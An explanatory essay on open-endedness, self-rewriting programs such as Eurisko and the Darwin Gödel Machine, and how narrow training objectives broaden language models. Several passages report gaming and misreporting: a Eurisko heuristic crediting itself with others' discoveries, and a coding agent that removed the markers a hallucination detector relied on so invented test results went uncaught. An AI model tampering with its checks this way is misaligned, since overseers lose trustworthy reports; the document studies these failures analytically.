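A process can keep producing new things without becoming any broader. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, explain this with a definition of open-endedness that depends on an observer. Suppose a system produces a series of items, and ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series meets two conditions, where E stands for the average:

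- It is novel. However many items the observer has seen, and whichever later item T we pick, a still later item T′ is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- It is learnable. Seeing more of the series makes any given later item easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned how the static is distributed. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

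The series of players that AlphaGo produced in training meets both conditions for human observers. Professionals can't predict the moves of the later versions, but they play better after studying the earlier ones. However, AlphaGo discovers only ways to play Go. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended but narrow, and note that this kind of self-play can't by itself lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different sciences.

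Their definition also allows for a ceiling on improvement, since it includes systems that are open-ended only for a limited period. A chess program could keep surprising people for years, then reach perfect play and stop improving.

The breadth of a program's abilities depends on how many different abilities its environment rewards, so a very large environment isn't necessarily a rich one. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and Go about 10¹⁷², but mastering either game leaves a program unable to do anything else.

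Researchers have tried to supply this variety by generating many worlds. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, a 2023 agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional environment with 25 billion task variants. The variants differed in the world's layout and the game to play there, and the training procedure favoured those the agent could learn most from. AdA gradually learned to handle tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training, some with little or no practice.

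This supports the view that richer environments produce broader abilities. It gives less support to the claim that any single goal would be enough, because the designers varied the goals along with the worlds. AdA's gains in ability also began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network. Larger networks and larger sets of tasks both led to broader abilities.

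POET, an earlier system, pairs each agent with a terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Agents trained this way can cross terrains that agents trained directly on those terrains cannot, because skills learned on one terrain help on the next. But POET's agents will also stop improving once they can cross every terrain that its settings allow. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI models able to generate simulated worlds, or the internet itself, could provide much more variety. AdA and POET could not add these sources themselves, so people would have to build a richer world for them.

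## Eurisko, the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaZero improved enormously, but it could not change the training code that improved it. Other programs can edit some or all of their own code, which brings them closer to the self-improving machine of the classic argument. Such a program needs a criterion for telling good edits from bad ones. If it can alter that criterion, its score may rise without the program getting any better at the task.

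The three best-known designs differ in who or what decides that an edit is an improvement.

| Design | What it can rewrite | What counts as an improvement | Can it alter that test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (from 1976) | Its own rules of thumb | A "worth" score for each rule | Yes, until its author protected part of the code |
| Gödel machine (2003, theoretical) | Any part of its code | A proof that the change raises expected utility | Only with a proof that this pays by the present test |
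| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code around a fixed language model | Scores on programming tests | Not directly, though one version found a way to fool it |

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976, as a successor to his Automated Mathematician, or AM. AM represented mathematical concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. For example, a program that checked whether two lists had the same length represented equality between numbers. AM made small changes to these programs, using hundreds of rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose changes that might be interesting. Lenat wrote the heuristics himself, and AM couldn't change them. They suited elementary concepts, and once AM had moved past those, it found little more of interest.

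Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, so one heuristic could work on another. For instance, a heuristic might be to try a more specialised version of any rule that usually fails but occasionally does very well. That heuristic could even apply to itself. Each heuristic had a worth of up to about 1,000, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and Eurisko gave more time to those with a high worth. Lenat said nothing good came out of the program for five years. Then he changed how it stored heuristics, which made them much easier to create and edit.

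Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. It tested designs in simulated battles, and in 1981 it won the US championship with 96 ships, most of them slow, lightly armoured and covered in small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Eurisko won again, partly because it had found that the rules let a player destroy their own damaged ships. The organisers said they would abolish the championship if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

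Lenat had helped Eurisko a good deal. He looked through the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko about 40%.

Eurisko couldn't tamper with the simulated battles that tested its fleets, but its heuristics could influence their own worth. One of the first heuristics the program created soon reached almost the highest worth possible, and Lenat couldn't see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Omohundro's chess robot could cheat in the same way by writing a larger number into its win counter.

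This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Of the three programs, Eurisko had the most freedom to change its own criterion, but it worked properly only after Lenat put a small part of its code out of the heuristics' reach.

Eurisko also stopped making discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had benefited from using Lisp, in which many elementary mathematical concepts are very short programs. A small change to one of these programs often produces another meaningful concept. More advanced concepts need longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produce nonsense. Eurisko's new format had made its heuristics short enough to edit usefully, but keeping more complicated discoveries short would have required a new vocabulary, and inventing one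 was much harder than editing a heuristic.

Searching for programs gets much harder as the programs get longer. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million possible programs of five symbols and about 10 trillion of ten. A computer that tests a thousand programs a second would finish the five-symbol programs in under an hour, but would need more than 300 years for the ten-symbol ones. Editing its own heuristics would help Eurisko only if the edits improved its search faster than the search became harder.

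### The Gödel machine's proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its environment and what earns it a reward. While that program works on the task, another searches for proofs about the whole machine. The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

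U = E[r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present step, T is the last step, r is the reward at each step, and E stands for the average over what might happen. The machine switches to new code as soon as it has proved that

U(switch now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching).

The new code can replace any part of the old, including the program that searches for proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that the theory also counts the time and resources the machine spends on proofs instead of earning rewards.

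Schmidhuber calls the rule optimal because the right-hand side includes any better rewrites that the search might find later. If a rewrite would bring in 110 more units of reward, but further searching would bring in 120 because a much better rewrite is likely to turn up soon, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching. It won't make a small improvement that rules out a larger one, at least when its axioms allow it to derive this. The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

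A Gödel machine's reward can be almost anything. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has a limited time to find a short route through a network, and its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route it finds. In another, it gets a reward for quickly proving or disproving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The design is a formal version of the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve. As with Omohundro's chess robot, fewer rewrites are worth the time they take as the deadline approaches.

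Like the chess robot, the Gödel machine has a reason to keep its goal. It could rewrite its reward only after proving that the change would bring more reward as currently defined.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, mainly because the proofs are too hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. The tool sounds useful, but it might make the language model that uses it perform worse, and nobody can prove from a practical set of axioms how a particular language model will respond. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof in the machine's system, so the machine must pass up any good rewrite whose benefit can't be proved there. If the new code relies on the same proof system as the old, the machine may also be unable to prove that its successor's proofs can be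 trusted, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with experiments. It works on a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model is frozen, meaning that nothing in the process changes it. Only the code around it changes, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps:

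1. An outer program chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature, following instructions that the researchers wrote.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a test of 10 programming tasks, followed by more tasks if it does well enough.
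5. The outer program puts the new agent in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The idea is that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks should also be better at improving itself, because it improves itself by programming. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes real problems in Python projects, and in Polyglot, it writes shorter programs in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the design removed to see which parts mattered.

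| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. In that version, the first agent made every change, so nothing the system learned could make it better at improving itself. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary trial and error, and recursion seems to have added the remaining 11 and 10 points.

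The archive mattered even more. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the best agent would have abandoned that lineage. About 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the versions without self-improvement or without an archive.

The changes were ones a sensible programmer might make. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, and a later one added a command to replace a single piece of text. Other agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. The final SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked. Some companies' private agents did better.

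The 38% on Polyglot probably overstates the agent's ability. It is the highest of many agents' scores on just 50 tasks, so it partly reflects luck. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% for the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the changes would help with other models, benchmarks and programming languages. With the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and an agent evolved only on Python tasks did nearly as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

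But an agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models very little. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the full benchmark from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains this small suggest that much of the agent's new code made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, though Zhang and colleagues present the figures as further evidence that the improvements generalise.

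One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent, with two in progress at a time. Most of the system's time goes on calls to a language model, which writes each new agent and then attempts the test tasks. AlphaGo Zero's rounds of training were far shorter.

The outer program required each parent agent to modify itself, and no agent could decline, do something else, or look for more computers. The experiment therefore shows that a program can improve by editing itself, but it is no evidence that a program with a goal would choose to.

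### An agent that fooled its test

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a different problem. When given a lot of text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a test it had never run. To detect this, they had the agent's code record special markers whenever it used a tool. If those markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the result. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding made-up results.

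One agent reached 1.67 points by making real progress. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original code, but it did this by removing the markers the detector looked for, so the model could still invent results without being caught. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detector's code from them. Agents cheated more often when they could see that code.

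Much the same happened with Eurisko, though its heuristics could change their own scores and these agents couldn't. The agents couldn't change the detector, but it relied on information from code they could edit. To be safe from this kind of tampering, a test must use evidence that the tested system can't alter.

### Choosing the better ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at programming will also be better at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's test score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

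Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two descendants pass 5 and 4. Together they pass 15 of 30, or 50%. If agent B passes only 4 but its two descendants pass 7 and 8, the total is 19 of 30, or 63%, so B is the more promising parent. Estimates of this kind correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

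Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true values that these estimates approximate could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that the tests are repeatable, and that proofs take no time. It usefully links the two designs, but it leaves out much of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did slightly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less than half as much processor time. All the systems in the comparison began with an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

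The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from 2025, also edits its whole codebase, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reached 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). We can't tell from these scores which method of self-improvement is best, because the systems used different language models, and a better model can raise the score without any improvement to the code around it.

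### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can become a better programmer, but it can't change the instructions for analysing its failures and proposing new features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The researchers started the meta agent with just an instruction to modify any part of the code.

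This makes more difference outside programming, where getting better at the task may not make a program better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues tried hyperagents on two such tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, first to walk and then, in the final test, to raise its body as high as possible.

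| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a meta agent that never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and about half the papers in the dataset had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' advantage over the version that people had to redesign for each task was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents did without this help.

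Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. Hyperagents from the first two tasks had to produce graders for solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, a task they had never seen. Each meta agent had 50 attempts and could no longer change itself. The original meta agent made no progress, while the experienced ones produced graders that scored 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent led to a score of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent led to 0.100.

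This is probably the clearest evidence that a program of this kind can get better at improving programs in general. The experienced meta agents had added a record of which changes had raised or lowered scores and a memory for notes on what to try next, both of which are useful in almost any project. One note recorded that the latest version had overcorrected and was now accepting 94% of papers.

But the advantage shrank with more time. After 200 rounds of changing themselves, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 on the grading task and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, which isn't a significant difference. Experience gave them a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the level they could eventually reach.

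Much of the system also stayed fixed, including the language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. That rule gives each agent a weight

w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))),

where a is the agent's score, n is its number of working offspring, and m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of about 0.15. An agent that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.5, so it is more than three times as likely to be the next parent. Zhang and colleagues have begun to let hyperagents edit this rule too. They note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

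### When the test can change

A fixed test lets researchers compare the first agent with the eightieth, which is how we know these systems improved. But it also limits how much improvement it can detect. An agent that solves 59 of 60 tasks can gain only one more, and after that the test can't distinguish a slightly better programmer from a vastly better one. The process therefore isn't open-ended, even if the program could go on getting better.

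One way round this is to let the test improve as well, but that is risky if the system controls both the test and the program being tested. If one program writes papers, another reviews them, and both score higher when a paper is accepted, the easiest way to raise the scores is to make the reviewer more lenient. Acceptance rates would rise without the papers improving, and the test would have drifted away from what people wanted to measure.

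In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a system designed to prevent this. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too. The system runs in periods. During each one, a single fixed reviewer judges every writer, while possible replacements compete on a separate set of cases with known answers, such as human decisions about real papers. At the end of the period, a replacement takes over only if it did better than the current reviewer on those cases. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, because they are not comparable with the new ones.

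The method limits how much worse the reviewer can get. If Q is a reviewer's true accuracy on the known cases, and each estimate of it is wrong by at most η, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement could be at most 4 points worse than the old reviewer. This guarantee covers only the known cases, not how well the reviewer judges a very different kind of paper.

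The extra reviewer helped even in programming, where ordinary tests were available. Using GPT-6 Astra at its low setting, the best agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar system with a fixed criterion. The gain on Polyglot was smaller, from 69.9% to 71.7%.

The results for writing depend heavily on the reviewer. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the new system's best writer and 21.8% of those by the comparison system's writer. But one reviewer accepted 86% of the new writer's papers and another only 5%, and no human reviewed them. In mathematics, the best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, this small advantage disappeared, and the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

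Iacob and colleagues did find and correct one kind of leniency. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, though its overall accuracy was lower. This worked because people noticed the problem and decided how to penalise it.

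So even the Red Queen Gödel Machine relies on a fixed set of tests and human judgements to decide whether a new reviewer takes over. People still decide what counts as an improvement by supplying that set, though they don't judge each change. The approach will be hardest to use for work that people can't judge reliably themselves.

### Whether any program can improve without limit

Long before these systems, so many learning programs had stalled that some researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examined whether it really is a fallacy by asking if there is a level of ability, which he called universality, from which a program could improve itself without limit. A machine that can build another as intelligent as itself has not necessarily reached this level, since each generation might only equal the last.

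Speed doesn't settle the question either, because a faster AI might still never understand anything that a person with enough time couldn't. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same price would run it a thousand times as fast. It could then read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

One argument against universality is that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they try. No individual human has shown runaway self-improvement either. Another argument is that every learner has to favour some explanations over others, or it could only list what it had seen. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, so any learner quick enough to be useful may have subjects it can't master.

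On the other side, Hall notes that living cells reproduce themselves all the time, although engineers had never built a factory that could. Without the example of cells, someone might have concluded that self-reproduction was impossible. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff also devised an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in any sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no fixed limit on how good the approximations can get.

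Hall finds the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories, die, and grow resistant to new ideas, but science as a whole keeps replacing its theories and has no obvious upper limit. The example also answers the argument about bias, because a community can try many biases and keep those that fit the world. Hall concludes that if we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of such machines that improves without limit.

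That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Science has no visible ceiling, but it is only a few centuries old, and a limit could lie well beyond what it has reached. Scientists also rely on experiments, whose results they can't edit. A community of AIs that only reviewed one another's work would lack this check and could drift, as a writer and a lenient reviewer would.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some small-scale support to Hall's point about communities. It reached 50% on SWE-bench with an archive of many agents, while the version that always built on its latest agent got stuck at 23%. But the agents in the archive are less varied than the members of a scientific community, because they all depend on the same language model and probably share many of its blind spots.

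Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared, because it would require many AIs at the level of research scientists. He guessed that scientists need an IQ of about 140, and that a faster machine with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done. He also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That was a poor guess, since language models became good at programming early, which is why systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine work. Hall also expected delay because scientists need time to develop a theory and engineers need more time to apply it. Early programming ability shortens only part of that work.

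There is also a mathematical limit on what self-editing can add. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a system's code as something it can change, and its language model, data and test results as outside resources. If those resources stay the same, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including the system's edits to its own improver. So an unchanging program with the same resources could solve any problem that a self-editing system can. Self-editing can make solutions much faster to find, which may matter more in practice, but going beyond that limit would require new resources. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, the most important resource is the language model, which had its broad abilities before the first edit.

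## Language models: broad ability from a single training objective

The language model inside a Darwin Gödel Machine could write code, summarise a contract and explain a joke before the system made its first edit. The model gained most of these abilities by training on one task, predicting the next word of a text. Because this task is narrow and its improvement criterion is fixed, language models are the strongest evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that getting better at one goal brings ability in many domains.

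### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower its average loss over a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_(N−1))]

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after seeing the first. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the total. A probability of 50% adds 0.7, and 90% adds 0.1.

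The knowledge that helps depends on the text.

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen plus twenty-five makes | forty-two | Arithmetic |
| The capital of Mongolia is | Ulaanbaatar | A fact |
| Mia left her keys in the drawer. While she was out, Tom moved them to the shelf. Mia came home and looked for them in the | drawer | Keeping track of what Mia believes |

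A model that tracked only where the keys had been might give "drawer" and "shelf" 50% each. One that also tracked Mia's beliefs could give "drawer" 90%, which would cut its loss on that word by about 0.6. But if only one word in 10,000 depends on somebody's mistaken belief, this skill lowers the average loss by only about 0.00006. A small model can reduce its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases, which helps explain why the rarer skills appeared only as models and their training data grew.

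A model can keep improving at next-word prediction after it surpasses humans. A scientific paper may report a measurement that nobody could have predicted without doing the experiment, and a model that could work out the result in advance would have a lower loss. The loss still has a minimum above zero, because some words depend on things that no reader could infer, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character. Next-word prediction is therefore not open-ended by the usual definition, although reaching that minimum may require far more than human skill.

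The objective also favours likely text, even when it is false. If most people who write about a myth repeat it, the best prediction is that a text about the myth will repeat it too.

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. It could produce a rough summary if a user added "TL;DR" to the end of an article, though nobody had trained it to summarise. GPT-3, released the next year, had 175 billion parameters and much the same objective. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got about 80% of three-digit sums right and a quarter of four-digit ones.

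Those models are now outdated. By late 2026, AI systems were proving open conjectures and could solve most of the programming tasks in DeepSWE. Developers now add several kinds of training after next-word prediction, so prediction alone does not account for these results.

### The same objective with narrower data

In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could work out from its internal activity which pieces were on which squares. So the model had learned something about the game itself, but nothing about any other subject, because its vocabulary consisted of the squares of the board.

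ProGen, a model that predicts the next amino acid in a protein, was trained on about 280 million protein sequences. It can generate sequences for enzymes that work in laboratory tests, but it can't add two numbers or define the word "enzyme".

These models have essentially the same objective as GPT-3, so the objective can't explain why GPT-3 is so much broader. The difference comes mainly from the data. This fits the conjecture in "Reward is enough", under which breadth depends on a rich environment, but it counts against the idea that choosing a single goal is enough.

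Human writing is also an unusual environment to learn from, because it records the thinking of people with many different aims, from curing diseases to selling cars. Kruel doubted that one mind with simple values could explore as widely as a society does. A language model doesn't settle that doubt, because it learned from what a society had already explored, and people chose the text for it.

### Practice with answers that a program can check

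After next-word prediction, developers often train a model by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward, R, of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets a score, A = (R − mean)/(standard deviation), which compares it with the others in its group.
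4. Training makes the words in answers with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training could hardly get started without next-word prediction, because a model that produced random words would practically never solve an equation. The imagined pebble collector has the same difficulty. A language model avoids it because its earlier training text included many worked solutions.

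### Whether practice in one field helps in others

This kind of training lets researchers test the fourth step more directly, by rewarding a model only for mathematics and then checking whether it gets better at anything else.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that others had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning for one version and training others to copy a larger model's worked solutions.

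Reinforcement learning raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and the score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. The score for following instructions hardly changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. The version that copied solutions with long written reasoning also improved at science, but fell to 21.9% in programming and 42.3% in following instructions. The form of training therefore made a large difference even when the subject was the same.

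In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics problems and base model, and added a model from another family, Gemma-3-12B. They trained both models by reinforcement learning for 200 steps.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
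| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but one got better at planning, science and tool use while the other got worse. The effect of mathematics training on other abilities evidently varies.

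The two studies also differ on Qwen's planning-test score before training. Huan and colleagues reported 10.7%, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported 54.3%. The scores after training were almost the same, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Much of the apparent gain in Huan and colleagues' study may therefore come from how they tested the model before training.

Results from smaller models are just as mixed. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%, because a drop from 64.8% to 39.2% on one test outweighed a rise from 70.1% to 82.0% on the other.

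They also trained the model on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on the game rose from 1% to 77%, and it got better at ordinary mathematics and puzzles, but its programming average fell to 29.6%. Mixing CountDown with general mathematics problems kept the programming average at 64.2%.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer to programming. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Its score on graduate-level science stayed at 43.4%.

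In another version, the model practised only on open-ended conversation, and a second AI scored its replies according to what people tend to prefer. This version was never shown a correct answer, but its score on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost matching the 79.8% of the version trained on mathematics. It also reached 49.0% in science and did far better in conversation. According to an error analysis, the gains in mathematics came mainly from fewer reasoning mistakes rather than tidier answers.

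One objective appears to have improved many abilities here, but it drew on far more human judgement than a goal such as counting paperclips would. The second AI was a language model, and Yin and colleagues suggest that its preferences may partly reflect whether an answer is correct. The conversations also covered many subjects.

### Why some fields gain more than others

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six fields, using 3,000 training problems from each. The model improved at mathematics, programming and science when it was trained on other fields. It improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when it was trained on the same task.

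They suspect that the base model's training data included a great deal about the first group and much less about the second. If so, training in one field mostly helps a model use what it has already learned about another. On this account, training on three thousand logic puzzles can make a model better at algebra because its earlier training data included a lot of algebra.

The same research gives an example of what training mainly in one field may leave out. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics solved about 1% of a set of Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. A model that started from the same base and practised in all six fields solved 39.4%.

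Other work partly supports this pattern. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on any of four fields helped with mathematics, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on their own data. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice at games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed levels of performance rather than relying only on test scores. It found improvement in nine of twelve pairs of fields, and mathematics was the best field to train on, but training on database queries made mathematics worse.

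Training harder toward one goal can also reduce the gains on other tasks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training set, the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% for a model trained on the full range of problems.

### Choosing among strategies the model already has

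Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mathematical model to explain both the gains and the losses. In the model, a system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to choose strategies that worked in training, including on new problems that resemble the old ones.

Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, a search through every case on 30%, and a remembered formula on 20%. Training then rewards algebra and search equally and reduces the use of remembered formulas to almost nothing. Algebra and search keep their relative shares, so algebra rises to 62.5% and search to 37.5%. The model is now more likely to choose the right strategy for a new kind of problem that needs a search, but it will nearly always fail on one that needs a remembered formula, which it could previously have solved in one attempt out of five.

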